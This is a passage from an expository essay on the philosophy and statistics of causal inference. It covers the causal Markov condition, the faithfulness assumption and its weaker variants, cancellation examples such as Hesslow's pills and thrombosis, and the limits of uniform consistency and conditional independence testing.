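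In *On the Role of the Markov Condition*, Neufeld and Kristtorn (2005) reply to Cartwright that people's intuitions about conditional independence in complex cases go wrong because of poor measurement and poorly chosen proxies. They also argue that methods of causal inference infer causal structures from the independences that actually occur, rather than applying the Markov condition to a subject matter. The first point may well explain some apparent counterexamples. The second is a weak reply, because these methods use the condition whenever they keep a line in the graph, and a badly measured common cause makes them keep lines they should remove.

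### Overlapping variables

Let X, Y and Z be a household's spending on food, fuel and clothes, and suppose that they are independent, with equal variances. Let U = X + Y be the spending on food and fuel, and W = Y + Z the spending on fuel and clothes. U and W have a correlation of .5 because they both include fuel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this pair of sums as a case in which the causal Markov condition typically fails because the variables are not properly distinct.

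It is difficult to say what "distinct" means here. The philosopher David Lewis faced the same question in his theory of causation. Typing the letters L-e-w is part of typing "Lewis" rather than a cause of it, so he excluded pairs of events in which one logically entails the other or includes it in space and time. But neither U nor W entails or includes the other, so his rule does not exclude them. Hausman and Woodward's test counts variables as distinct if someone can set each separately. It gave a sensible answer for the factory's chemical and pollutant, but it also counts U and W as distinct, because a household can change U alone by spending more on food and W alone by spending more on clothes.

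A stricter rule would forbid variables that share any component. This works for sums whose components we know, but as a general rule it faces the dartboard problem, since any two correlated outcomes of a chance process overlap in the space of possibilities. Another option is to add fuel (Y) to the graph as though it were a common cause of U and W. U and W are independent given Y, but the arrows from Y would mean "is a part of" rather than "causes".

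In *Why adoption of causal modeling methods requires some metaphysics*, Andersen describes how easily variables can overlap in practice. Some physiologists study the capillaries of the kidney, over short times and small distances, while others study the whole renal system. When they combine their data, two variables may measure almost the same thing, and a single event may count as an instance of both.

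Suppose the kidney's blood flow has three kinds of disturbance, each occurring independently in a tenth of all hours. One laboratory's variable covers the first two kinds, and another's covers the last two. Each laboratory records a disturbance in 19 per cent of hours. Both do so in 10.9 per cent, three times the 3.6 per cent expected under independence, although the variables are connected only by the events they share. Andersen adds that such a correlation persists under intervention. If an experimenter changes one variable by producing the shared kind of event, the other changes too, and it looks as though one causes the other.

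Andersen calls double-counting "a modelling mistake, not a metaphysical issue". That is right for the kidney and the household, where we can see which events or sums the variables share and redefine the variables. It is less clear that there is a mistake when nobody knows what the variables share. Without a general account of when variables are distinct, no one has established exactly where the causal Markov condition applies.

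### Feedback

The causal graphs so far have no cycles, but many systems do. Suppose that two sisters affect each other's moods. Let A and B be their moods, and X and Y how well each one's day went, so that X → A, Y → B, and arrows run both ways between A and B:

A = X + .5 × B + error

B = Y + .5 × A + error

X, Y and the errors are independent, each with variance 1. The direct causes of A are X and B, and Y is not an effect of A. The screening-off form of the condition therefore requires A and Y to be independent given X and B, but their partial correlation given X and B is −.32.

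The correlation between A and Y given B is negative because B is an effect of A as well as a cause. If the second sister is cheerful after a bad day, the first was probably cheerful too and cheered her up. Holding B fixed blocks its influence on A, but it also makes A and Y dependent because B is a collider between them.

The d-separation form does not require A and Y to be independent. It does require X and Y to be independent, both when nothing is fixed and when A and B are both fixed, and they are. With A and B fixed, the first equation ties X only to the first error and the second ties Y only to the second error, so X gives no information about Y. The three standard forms of the condition are equivalent for acyclic graphs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, but not for systems with feedback. For linear feedback systems with independent errors, the d-separation form is the one that still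 holds.

It does not survive in general. Suppose that X and Y determine how strongly each sister responds to the other:

A = X × B + error

B = Y × A + error

The graph is the same as before. Solving the two equations together introduces a factor of |1 − XY| into the joint probability density, and this factor cannot be written as a function of X times a function of Y. So X and Y are now dependent given A and B, although A and B d-separate them.

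The common reply is that causes take time. The first sister's mood at noon affects the second's at one o'clock, which affects the first's at two. A graph with a separate variable for each hour has no cycles, so the condition can hold in its ordinary form. Andersen grants that this works in principle, but points out that it requires data collected in very specific ways. Some of the kidney's cycles last hours, some last minutes and many are shorter, and some have no fixed length because they follow the heartbeat. To choose a time step short enough for all of them, researchers need knowledge of the system that they were hoping to gain. Where the data are only averages over many cycles, the ordinary condition does not apply, and for non-linear systems d-separation can fail as well. Andersen thinks that most systems in biomedical physiology are cyclical.

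### Choosing and aggregating variables

A rule for choosing variables would remove much of this trouble. Total cholesterol illustrates what such a rule would have to do. Suppose, as doctors long believed, that one component, L, raises the risk of heart disease and another, D, lowers it by as much. The risk is R = L − D + error, and total cholesterol is T = L + D. Diet raises L and exercise raises D, each with a separate error, and every independent term again has variance 1.

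Someone who measures only total cholesterol would draw arrows from diet to the total and from the total to risk. The condition then requires diet and risk to be independent given the total, but their partial correlation is .52, because among people with the same total, those with the worse diet have more L and less D. Raising the total by one unit also has no single effect on risk, since risk would go up if we did it through L and down if we did it through D.

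If the risk were L + D + error, using the total would cause no problems. The total would screen off diet from risk, and raising it would have the same effect on risk however it was done. An aggregate is safe to use if everything it affects responds to its components only through the aggregate. Recording pressure as "high" or "low" fails this test because storms responded to differences within each category. Papineau tentatively suggests a similar test for large-scale quantities in general, counting as natural those that obey regular laws at their own level, as the temperature of a gas does. But checking that an aggregate passes requires data on its components, and a researcher with those data would not need the aggregate.

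Adding variables can also create problems. The morning's air pressure, the evening's pressure and the fall between them could all count as common causes of the mercury's drop and the storm, so causal sufficiency, taken literally, would require a graph with all three. But any two of them determine the third, so most combinations of values are impossible, and probabilities conditional on those combinations are undefined. Woodward therefore requires that every combination of the variables' values be possible, which means leaving out one of the three.

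Papineau describes how purely probabilistic theories of causation could avoid relying on causal sufficiency by counting as causal only the patterns that persist when more variables are added. Researchers can use this as a check. For example, the link between sea levels and bread prices should disappear when each quantity's own past is added to the study. Passing the check is never conclusive, because there is always another variable to try.

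Andersen reports that Woodward answers such difficulties by saying there is always some way of choosing the variables so that the condition holds. Andersen replies that this only restates the problem, because a physiologist needs to know whether a particular choice is one of the good ones. Andersen thinks it would help to have criteria that researchers could check, with typical examples of variables that meet them and variables that do not. Andersen also gives a practical reason for insisting that causes and effects be distinct. The condition is much more likely to hold if they are, and we can then use the methods that depend on it. That is a good reason to look for distinct variables, but it does not tell researchers when they have found them. If the only sign of success is that the condition holds, no correlation could ever count against the condition.

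## What justifies faithfulness, the assumption that independence is never accidental?

The PC algorithm deletes the line between two variables as soon as it finds them independent, and only faithfulness justifies the deletion. The deletion is a mistake in the system where rainfall's two effects on irrigation cancel. Philosophers usually discuss the problem using Hesslow's 1976 example of birth control pills and thrombosis, the formation of blood clots.

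Birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis through their effect on the blood. They also lower the risk by preventing pregnancy, which can itself cause thrombosis. Suppose that pills directly raise the probability of thrombosis by .3 and lower the probability of pregnancy by .6, and that pregnancy raises the probability of thrombosis by .5. (The real effects are far smaller.) The total effect of the pills on the probability of thrombosis is then .3 − .6 × .5, which is 0.

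| | Pregnancy | Thrombosis if not pregnant | Thrombosis if pregnant | Thrombosis overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pills | .7 | .1 | .6 | .45 |
| Pills | .1 | .4 | .9 | .45 |

Pills and thrombosis are independent, although pills cause thrombosis by two routes. No other independence holds among the three variables. PC therefore deletes the line between pills and thrombosis and, because it found them independent without conditioning on pregnancy, makes pregnancy a collider: pills → pregnancy ← thrombosis. This graph fits the probabilities perfectly, but it wrongly implies that thrombosis raises the probability of pregnancy from .51 to .93 among women who don't take pills. No amount of data on the three variables would reveal the mistake.

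The mistake matters to a woman who already uses another reliable contraceptive. Pills would raise her risk of thrombosis from 0.1 to 0.4, but anyone who believed the graph would tell her they make no difference.

Independence can also be accidental without opposing paths. Two people each toss a fair coin, and a bell rings with probability .2 if the coins match and .8 if they differ. If the first coin lands heads, the second matches it half the time, so the bell rings with probability .5 × .2 + .5 × .8 = .5. The same is true if the first coin lands tails. The bell is therefore independent of each coin, although both cause it. This depends on the coins being fair. If the first coin landed heads 60 per cent of the time, the bell would ring with probability .44 when the second coin landed heads and .56 when it landed tails.

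*High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski, 2026) extends the pattern to three fair coins and a variable that records, with 90 per cent accuracy, whether the number of heads is odd. Any three of the four variables are independent of one another, so a method that tested every pair, unconditionally or with one other variable fixed, would find no connections.

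### The measure-zero argument

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines defend faithfulness by arguing that almost no settings of a system violate it. Take a linear version of Hesslow's graph, in which a is the effect of pills on pregnancy, b the effect of pregnancy on thrombosis and c the direct effect of pills on thrombosis. The two routes cancel only if c = −a × b. The possible settings of a, b and c fill a three-dimensional space, and those that cancel form a surface in it, which has no volume.

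The same is true of every linear system with normal errors. An independence that the graph does not entail requires the strengths of the arrows to satisfy some polynomial equation. The solutions of such an equation have no volume, and there are only finitely many possible independences among the variables, so the unfaithful settings have measure zero. In 1995 Meek proved the corresponding theorem for discrete variables, where the settings are the probabilities of each variable given its parents.

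To get from volume to probability, we must assume that the settings come from a smooth distribution, roughly one that gives no surface positive probability. Zhang and Spirtes, in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, point out that the priors Bayesians commonly use meet this condition, but that the argument has little force for non-Bayesians who worry about the worst case.

Cartwright objects that the theorem has no bearing on how nature or people actually set the causal strengths. Combinations in which all four legs of a table are the same length also have measure zero among all possible combinations, but carpenters aim for them.

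A defender of faithfulness can reply that causal influences almost never cancel exactly. According to Weinberger (2017), in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, Steel showed that exact cancellation has probability zero as long as each causal strength varies continuously whatever values the others take. Exact cancellation would then require the strengths to be perfectly coordinated. This is a good reply to worries about exact cancellation, but near-cancellation may be common, and it is enough to mislead a method that works from a finite sample.

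### Cancellation by design and by evolution

Cartwright and Hoover both argue that we should expect causal effects to cancel when somebody wants them to. Hoover's cases concern the control of an economy. Suppose a central bank raises interest rates by just enough to offset the effect of higher oil prices on inflation. Oil prices and inflation will then be uncorrelated because the bank does its job well, and anyone who assumes faithfulness will conclude that higher oil prices do not cause inflation. Steel gives the example of a city that improves its roads, expects people to drive faster, and hires just enough police to keep traffic deaths unchanged.

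Evolution can have the same result. Andersen's example is an animal that keeps its temperature steady. Running heats the body directly, but it also causes sweating, which cools the body. The two effects roughly cancel, since animals in which they did not cancel tended to die. *When Dependence Disappears* describes how effects can also cancel without design or selection. In non-linear systems that change over time, one variable may push another up in some states and down in others. Averaged over a long record, these effects can partly cancel, leaving a dependence too weak to notice.

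Weinberger begins the reply by pointing out that the strengths in a causal model are constants, so it is unclear what it means, throughout the debate, to call some combination of them probable. Weinberger suggests treating each strength as depending on further variables that differ from one population to another. The effect of better roads on speeding, for example, depends on how many police a city has.

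If causal strengths match by design, they are correlated across populations, and by the causal Markov condition this correlation must have a source. The city's planners find out how deadly speeding is before they decide how many police to hire. So whatever makes speeding deadly also affects how much people speed, through the planners' decision, and is an omitted common cause of speeding and deaths. For the running animal, the source is selection. Survival is a collider, because it depends on both the heating and the sweating mechanism, and physiologists study only the survivors.

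On this view, the examples violate causal sufficiency or involve a selected population, and researchers should already have been trying to avoid both. Once the model includes the missing variables, faithfulness fails only if the paths cancel for every value of those variables. The planners could have decided to hire nobody, and then the paths would not have cancelled.

This explains well where coordination comes from, but it helps less when a researcher's data come from the districts of one city, where the planners made a single decision. Causal sufficiency allows the omission of a common cause that never varies, so roads, speeding and deaths are causally sufficient in this city, but their distribution is still unfaithful. Similarly, a physiologist cannot add the animals that died out to the data. Weinberger accepts that researchers often lack the variables they need and claims only that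 judging whether faithfulness holds takes the same kind of knowledge as judging whether there is confounding.

Cancellation can also be a coincidence, and coincidences can be likely. Two coins that each land heads nine times in ten will usually both land heads, though nothing coordinates them. Weinberger therefore doesn't claim that coincidental cancellation is rare, and prefers faithful models for two other reasons. First, an unfaithful model leaves the match between its causal strengths unexplained, although such matches ordinarily have an explanation. Physicists make a similar complaint when they call a model fine-tuned, a term that *A sideways look at faithfulness for quantum correlations* (2020) uses in discussing entangled particles. Second, a faithful model predicts every independence in the data from its arrows alone, whereas an unfaithful model's causal strengths must be adjusted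 to fit. Weinberger admits that these advantages offer little help in a field where faithfulness is known to fail often.

### Payments to released prisoners

Glymour and his students had used a version of the second reason since 1987, calling it Spearman's principle after the psychologist Charles Spearman. The principle is to prefer, other things being equal, models that entail the observed constraints whatever the strengths of their arrows. Cartwright replied that this treats the strengths as secondary, when they are as much a part of nature as the arrows. Their disagreement centred on an experiment with released prisoners, the Transitional Aid Research Project.

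Glymour describes the experiment, in which Texas and Georgia each chose a random group of newly released prisoners and paid them monthly for six months through the state unemployment commission. After a year, police in each state had rearrested the same proportion of this group as of other released prisoners.

The project leaders nevertheless concluded that payments reduce crime. They supposed that the payments had discouraged people from working, and that unemployment leads to crime. Since the recipients had not committed more crimes, they reasoned that the money must have prevented exactly as much crime as the unemployment caused. Nobody had collected data on who was working. Hans Zeisel, a sociologist on the committee that oversaw the experiment, resigned in protest. He thought the obvious explanation was that the payments had no effect.

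The states had assigned the payments at random, so both sides could agree that the payments had no overall effect on crime. They disagreed about whether two opposite effects had cancelled out. Glymour and his students accepted Zeisel's conclusion but denied his claim that a randomised experiment always has only one possible interpretation. Cartwright thought the answer depended on whether unemployment causes crime, and that "there is no way to know short of looking".

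Glymour replies that his rule amounts to a prior that gives no probability to models whose mechanisms cancel. Without such a prior, he says, inference from observational data would be hopeless, because one can always postulate hidden causes that exactly offset an observed association. He adds that without this prior no one could conclude from a social experiment that a treatment does nothing, because the treated group almost always differs from the other group in something besides the treatment.

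He is right that we need some presumption against cancellation, but a prior of zero goes further, because no evidence could overturn it. Cartwright's demand was reasonable in this case, because records of who had jobs would have tested the first step of the leaders' argument. The leaders had the weakest position, since they had no evidence for either mechanism and the two would have had to cancel in Georgia as well as in Texas.

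### Minimality and the meaning of an arrow

Causal minimality, one part of faithfulness, is better justified than the rest. It requires that no arrow can be deleted from the causal graph without violating the Markov condition. In *Intervention, determinism, and the causal minimality condition*, Zhang and Spirtes (2011) argue that minimality follows from the interventionist account of causation if the causal Markov condition holds and every combination of values has a positive probability.

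On that account, X is a direct cause of Y if changing X by intervention changes the probability of Y for at least one setting of all the other variables. Suppose the graph has an arrow from X to Y, but Y is independent of X given Y's other parents. Since every combination of the parents' values occurs, the observed probability of Y for each combination equals the probability we would get by setting the parents to those values. Changing X alone would then never change the probability of Y, so X is not a direct cause of Y and the arrow does not belong in the graph.

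The argument needs positive probabilities, a requirement that exact relations between variables violate. Suppose a switch turns on both a lamp and a heater, and a seedling's growth depends on the light and the warmth. The variables are the switch, the lamp and the growth, so the heater's effect appears as a direct arrow from the switch to the growth. If the lamp is on exactly when the switch is, the switch gives no further information about growth once we know the state of the lamp. The arrow then makes no difference to the probabilities, but it is correct, because the switch would still affect growth if someone unscrewed the bulb.

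Zhang and Spirtes think that a pragmatic case for minimality remains even then, and that it matters how people will use the inferred graph for counterfactual reasoning. A graph without the arrow does no harm to someone who only ever uses the switch, but it misleads someone who unscrews the bulb.

Anyone who accepts the interventionist account therefore needs few further assumptions to justify minimality, but minimality rules out few graphs. For every ordering of the variables, some graph consistent with it satisfies both minimality and the Markov condition. In Hesslow's example, both the true graph and the false collider satisfy minimality.

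### What faithfulness adds

If minimality is too weak and faithfulness is hard to defend, an assumption in between might be better. In *The three faces of faithfulness*, Zhang and Spirtes (2015) distinguish three benefits of faithfulness. It reduces the number of graphs that fit a given distribution, speeds up the search, and makes the search reliable with less data. They show that faithfulness is stronger than it needs to be for the first purpose.

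Pearl's version of minimality is a weaker assumption than faithfulness. It requires that no other graph satisfying the Markov condition entails all the independences of the true graph and others as well. Suppose that some graph H is faithful to the distribution, and let G be any graph that satisfies both the Markov condition and Pearl's minimality. Every independence that G entails holds in the distribution, so H entails it too. If H entailed any others, G would violate Pearl's minimality. The two graphs therefore entail the same independences, and G is faithful as well. Whenever a faithful graph exists, the two assumptions leave exactly the same candidates. When no graph is faithful, Pearl's minimality still leaves at least one candidate, whereas faithfulness leaves none.

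The extra strength of faithfulness lets a search delete the line between two variables after finding a single independence between them, so PC can avoid most tests that hold many variables fixed. For categorical data on a few thousand cases, the usual test has little power once it holds more than four or five variables fixed. In studies of gene networks, which may have thousands of variables and only dozens of samples, the exhaustive version of the search cannot run at all.

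Zhang and Spirtes compare only the constraint-based methods known at the time, and the trade-off is not inevitable. The algorithm by Franquesa Monés and colleagues uses close to the smallest possible number of tests and also returns the correct equivalence class for some distributions that violate faithfulness.

### Which failures the data can reveal

Faithfulness links the data to an unknown graph, but part of it can be tested, because we can check whether the distribution is faithful to any graph at all. Zhang and Spirtes call a failure detectable if the distribution is faithful to no graph, and undetectable if it is faithful to a graph other than the true one. Hesslow's three variables are an undetectable failure. The bell is a detectable one. Every pair of its variables is independent, which suggests a graph with no arrows, but each pair becomes dependent when we hold the third variable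 fixed, which such a graph doesn't allow.

Measuring more variables can also make Hesslow's cancellation detectable. If researchers measure the chemical through which pills cause thrombosis, the graph becomes a diamond, with one route from pills to thrombosis through the chemical and the other through pregnancy. Pills and thrombosis are independent when nothing is fixed, because the routes cancel. They are also independent when the chemical and pregnancy are both fixed, because that blocks both routes.

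These two results conflict, because under faithfulness the sets that make pills and thrombosis independent should either all include pregnancy or all leave it out. PC misses the conflict because it considers only the first such set it finds. A variant called conservative PC looks for other sets, and if some include the middle variable and others don't, it leaves open whether that variable is a collider.

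Some detectable failures of faithfulness do not involve cancelling routes. In an example by McDermott, a terrorist is about to press a detonator with his right hand when a dog bites that hand, so he uses his left. The bite affects how he presses the button, and pressing the button causes the explosion, but the bite makes no difference to whether the bomb goes off. An argument about coincidental strengths seems not to apply here, because the button works the same whichever hand presses it. The failure is still detectable, because the bite and the explosion are independent whether or not we hold the manner of pressing fixed.

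Zhang and Spirtes prove that, given the Markov condition and minimality, every undetectable failure of faithfulness involves a triangle, meaning three variables that are all adjacent to one another, in which two or more connections between a pair of the variables cancel. They conclude that the usual defences of faithfulness are most plausible for these undetectable failures. One defence is that exact cancellation is unlikely. The other appeals to simplicity, since a faithful graph, when there is one, is simpler than any other that fits equally well. Neither defence covers cases like the dog bite, but we can test for those.

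The theorem also gives a reason to trust the methods more when the causal graph has few arrows, and so few triangles. But it gives no such reason for cases involving policy. Zhang and Spirtes mention Hoover's macroeconomic cases as an exception to the claim that cancellation is unlikely.

### Weaker assumptions compared

If some failures of faithfulness are detectable, a method can assume only part of it and test the rest. Adjacency faithfulness is the assumption that two adjacent variables are dependent conditional on any set of other variables. It justifies deleting lines from the graph, and it is the only assumption conservative PC needs besides the Markov condition. Triangle faithfulness requires, in effect, only that the connections among three mutually adjacent variables do not cancel.

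Forster, Raskutti and colleagues, in *The Frugal Inference of Causal Relations*, propose a different kind of rule, frugality, under which one chooses a graph with the fewest arrows among those that satisfy the Markov condition. They justify it on the grounds that a graph with fewer arrows has more testable implications. If we start with an arrow between every pair of variables and delete arrows one at a time, each deletion adds an independence that the earlier deletions did not imply. Whenever a faithful graph exists, the most frugal graphs are exactly the faithful ones, so frugality never does worse than faithfulness.

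The next table lists the graphs that remain possible under each assumption in five cases. In the "one intermediate" case, researchers measure a blood chemical that lies between pregnancy and thrombosis, while the pills' other effect on thrombosis is still a direct arrow.

| Case | Faithfulness | Adjacency faithfulness | Minimality and triangle faithfulness | Frugality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesslow, three variables | false collider | false collider | false collider | false collider |
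| Hesslow, diamond | none | true class | true class | true class |
| Hesslow, one intermediate | none | none | true class | true class and one rival |
| Coins and bell | none | none | three colliders, one of them true | three colliders, one of them true |
| Dog bite | none | four graphs, one of them true | four graphs, one of them true | four graphs, one of them true |

None of the weaker assumptions helps with Hesslow's original example. In the other four cases, faithfulness rules out every graph. Frugality keeps the true graph among the candidates in all four, as does minimality combined with triangle faithfulness. Adjacency faithfulness keeps it only for the diamond and the dog bite. In the third row's rival graph, thrombosis causes the chemical, the chemical causes pregnancy, and pills affect both the chemical and pregnancy. This graph has four arrows, like the true one, so frugality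 does not favor either. It fits the data only if two connections cancel within its triangle of pills, chemical and pregnancy, so triangle faithfulness excludes it.

Frugality can do better when the accidental independence involves a different pair of variables. In a case with the same structure, intelligence affects the choice of school, the school teaches networking skills, and both intelligence and those skills help someone win a Nobel Prize. Looking only at laureates introduces a negative correlation between intelligence and school choice, which might exactly cancel intelligence's positive effect on that choice. No graph is then faithful, but Forster and colleagues show that only the true equivalence class has the fewest arrows.

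Frugality takes a lot of computation, however. To be sure that no graph has fewer arrows, one has to consider every possible ordering of the variables, and ten variables have more than three and a half million orderings. Under triangle faithfulness, an independence no longer shows that two variables are not adjacent, so the known algorithm searches exhaustively and then marks some lines as unknown. Conservative PC needs the least computation of these options, since its worst-case computation grows at about the same rate as PC's, but it fails on the bell example.

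Lee and colleagues designed an assumption for cases like the bell. It allows the dependence between two connected variables to appear only when up to k others are fixed. The bell needs k = 1, and the version with three coins needs k = 2. The user has to choose k, and a larger k requires more tests.

### Correlation instead of independence

All these assumptions are weaker than faithfulness. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, consider covariance-faithfulness, which is neither weaker nor stronger than faithfulness. It is the assumption that a partial correlation is zero exactly when the graph d-separates the two variables. For jointly normal variables, it is equivalent to the Markov condition and faithfulness together, because a partial correlation is then zero exactly when the variables are conditionally independent.

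They give an example that satisfies faithfulness but not covariance-faithfulness. Let three errors each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently, and let

X = first error

Y = X + second error

Z = 2 × X − Y + third error

X causes both Y and Z, and Y causes Z. Substituting for X and Y gives Z = first error − second error + third error. Y and Z share the first two errors, but the second has opposite signs in the two variables, so their correlation is zero. They are still dependent, because the values Z can take depend on Y. If Y is 2 or −2, the first two errors are equal and cancel in Z, which is then 1 or −1. If Y is 0, the first two errors differ, and Z can be 1, −1, 3 or −3.

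No conditional independence holds among the three variables, so the distribution is faithful to the true graph, which has an arrow between every pair. A method that tests for independence would keep all three lines. A method that looks only at correlations would delete the line between Y and Z and conclude that both cause X. Kugler and colleagues also give an example of the reverse, so neither assumption implies the other.

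They add that the measure-zero argument was first made for linear systems with normal errors, where the two assumptions coincide, so it supports both equally. They see no principled reason to prefer faithfulness combined with restrictions on the form of the equations over covariance-faithfulness alone, and attribute the preference to convention. Outside linear systems, however, there is a reason to treat the two differently. Suppose a common cause affects two variables through its square and is distributed symmetrically around zero. The causal Markov condition makes the effects independent given their cause. But partial correlation adjusts only for the cause's linear influence, so it stays positive between the effects, and covariance-faithfulness fails without any cancellation.

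## How reliable is the inference with real data?

Researchers have a finite number of cases, in which a very weak dependence looks like independence, so a near-cancellation can mislead them as badly as an exact one. The usual argument for faithfulness, that exact cancellation is a rare accident, does not cover near-cancellations.

A small change to the system in which rainfall's two effects on irrigation cancel shows the problem. Let X be rainfall, Z soil moisture and Y irrigation, with

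Z = X + error (variance 2)

Y = .5 × Z − .48 × X + error (variance .5)

If the last coefficient were −.5, rainfall and irrigation would be independent. Instead, their correlation is .02. The distribution is faithful, and with unlimited data the PC algorithm would keep all three lines without arrows. If a test fails to detect the correlation, PC deletes the line between rainfall and irrigation and returns rainfall → moisture ← irrigation. A farmer who fitted this graph to the data would expect an extra unit of irrigation to raise moisture by a full unit, although irrigation has no effect on moisture in this system.

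Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and aim for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real dependence. Detecting a correlation of r then takes about (2.8/r)² cases, or about 20,000 when r is .02.

| Cases | Chance of detecting the correlation of .02 | Chance that PC wrongly makes irrigation a cause of moisture |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 29% | 71% |
| 20,000 | 81% | 19% |
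| 50,000 | 99% | 1% |

### Pointwise and uniform consistency

In this example, PC does reach the correct result given enough data. A method is pointwise consistent if, for each system that its assumptions allow, the chance of a serious error falls to zero as the data grow. According to Glymour, the Markov condition, faithfulness and independent sampling are enough for pointwise consistency in a variety of settings, including acyclic systems with hidden common causes and linear systems with feedback but no hidden common causes.

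The sample size needed can differ from one system to the next, however. If the leftover correlation were .002 instead of .02, the farmer would need about two million cases. Since the leftover correlation can be as small as we like, no number of cases is enough for every system. Uniform consistency is stronger, requiring that a single sample size keep the chance of error below a chosen level for all systems. Glymour notes that only uniform consistency guarantees confidence intervals that shrink to a point as the data grow, and that some statisticians reject any procedure without it, even where that rules out every procedure.

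A randomised trial that is too small may overlook an effect, but that effect is probably small. Inference from conditional independence lacks this safeguard. In the irrigation example, the test overlooks a tiny correlation, and this leads to a large mistake about irrigation.

In 2003 James Robins, Richard Scheines, Peter Spirtes and Larry Wasserman proved that this problem is general. Suppose we assume the causal Markov condition and faithfulness, but either do not know the time order of the variables or cannot rule out hidden common causes. Then no test of whether an effect has a given non-zero size is uniformly consistent, except a test that is always inconclusive. This is because, as in the example, arbitrarily close to a distribution in which the effect has that size, there is a faithful distribution from another graph in which it doesn't. The problem does not come from testing the correlations,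 since uniformly consistent tests of correlations exist for normal variables.

If there are no hidden common causes, knowing the time order helps here, as it did with exact cancellation. The test for an arrow from rainfall to irrigation then holds moisture fixed, and roughly thirty cases are enough to detect the partial correlation of about −.48.

### How much of the space is nearly unfaithful?

One way to restore uniform consistency is to assume that near-cancellations do not occur. In *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, first presented in 2003, Zhang and Spirtes (2012) define λ-strong-faithfulness for normal variables. It requires every correlation or partial correlation to be larger than some fixed number λ unless the graph entails that it is zero. Under this assumption, however small λ is, the standard methods are uniformly consistent without modification,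 including FCI, which allows hidden common causes. Zhang and Spirtes add that, for any smooth prior over the strengths of the arrows, choosing a small enough λ makes the probability that strong faithfulness fails as small as one likes.

Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, worked out how low λ has to be for linear systems with normal errors of equal variance, assuming that each arrow's strength is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. The measure-zero argument covers only exact violations of faithfulness, which form surfaces. Arrow strengths that nearly violate faithfulness form slabs around those surfaces, and the slabs have volume. There are also many slabs, because ten variables have 11,520 correlations and partial correlations, and each one that the graph does not force to zero contributes a slab.

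They simulated 10,000 random graphs for each setting. For sparse graphs with ten variables and an average of two neighbours each, the proportion of nearly unfaithful systems was close to 1 for λ = .1, about .9 for λ = .01 and about .7 for λ = .001. Detecting a correlation of .001 at the usual standards takes nearly eight million cases.

These numbers combine two causes of near-unfaithfulness, weak arrows and paths that nearly cancel, which matter to different degrees. In a tree, only one path connects any two variables, so nothing can cancel, and a tree is nearly unfaithful only because some of its arrows are weak. Uhler and colleagues prove that for a tree with p variables the proportion is at least 1 − (1 − λ)^(p − 1), which for λ = .01 is 9 per cent with ten variables and 63 per cent with a hundred. The proportion for trees fell sharply when they excluded arrow strengths between −.25 and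 .25, and missing a weak arrow is usually a minor error.

In some graphs, one cause affects one outcome through several intermediate variables. The smallest is the diamond from Hesslow's example, with two routes from pills to thrombosis. For λ = .01, the lower bound is 6 per cent for the diamond but more than 99.9 per cent when there are eight routes. Excluding weak arrows makes hardly any difference here, because the effects of strong arrows can also cancel.

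These results are a serious warning for anyone who applies PC to many variables. Even for trees, strong faithfulness at the level PC requires becomes unrealistic unless the number of variables grows more slowly than the square root of the number of cases, and studies of gene networks often have far more variables than cases. But the proportion of nearly unfaithful systems isn't PC's error rate. A system counts as nearly unfaithful if even one of its thousands of partial correlations is too small, and most of the inferred graph may still be correct. PC doesn't rely on all of these correlations, but counting just the ones it uses lowers the proportion only slightly. The proportions are also calculated from a uniform distribution of arrow strengths, which was chosen for convenience, and nobody knows how the strengths of real arrows are distributed.

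Weaker assumptions than strong faithfulness also help. Zhang and Spirtes propose a k-constraint, under which the correlation between two variables, whatever one holds fixed, is at least k times the strength of any direct effect between them, so small correlations indicate small effects. This allows weak arrows but excludes the irrigation system for any k above about .04, since a direct effect of −.48 leaves a correlation of only .02. Under this constraint, PC is uniformly consistent only if it is modified to return "no conclusion" when some correlations are too weak to rely on. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2015) applies a similar restriction only to triangles, where undetectable cancellations occur. Its estimator also reports an effect as unknown in some cases, such as when the estimated graph fails a test of the Markov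 condition.

These are real gains, but researchers cannot test any of the assumptions with their data, because the systems the assumptions exclude produce almost the same data as systems they allow.

### Can anyone test conditional independence?

The examples so far have had linear relations and normal variables, so X and Y are independent given Z exactly when their partial correlation is zero. For the general case, Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no test can be both generally valid and useful when Z is continuous. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5 per cent of the time for every distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z, it also detects dependence at most 5 per cent of the time, whatever the form of the dependence and however large the sample.

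An extreme case helps explain the result. Suppose the far decimal places of the soil moisture record the rainfall in a code that nobody knows. The exact moisture then determines the rainfall, so irrigation gives no further information about it, and rainfall and irrigation are independent given moisture. To anyone without the code, the far decimals look like noise, and the data seem to come from a system in which rainfall and irrigation are dependent given moisture. A test that avoids false alarms in the first system therefore cannot detect the dependence in the second.

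The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary independence, where nothing is held fixed. To test for it, one can shuffle the values of Y among the cases many times and see whether the real data stand out from the shuffled versions. The theorem also doesn't apply if Z takes only a few values, since one can then test within each group of cases that share a value of Z, as long as the groups are large enough.

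Like the result on uniform consistency, this is about the worst case, and real rainfall data presumably involve no such code. The user of a test therefore has to assume something about how smoothly the variables depend on Z. Shah and Peters offer a test that makes this assumption easy to judge. One predicts X from Z and Y from Z with any regression method, multiplies the two prediction errors in each case, and checks whether the products average to zero. The test is valid if the regressions estimate the expected values of X and Y given Z accurately enough. Roughly, the product of the mean squared errors of these estimates must shrink faster than 1/n for n cases. With 10,000 cases and variables of variance 1, a mean squared error well below .01 for each regression would be enough.

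The test still misses dependences that leave the prediction errors uncorrelated, like the one in the earlier example that satisfied faithfulness but not covariance-faithfulness.

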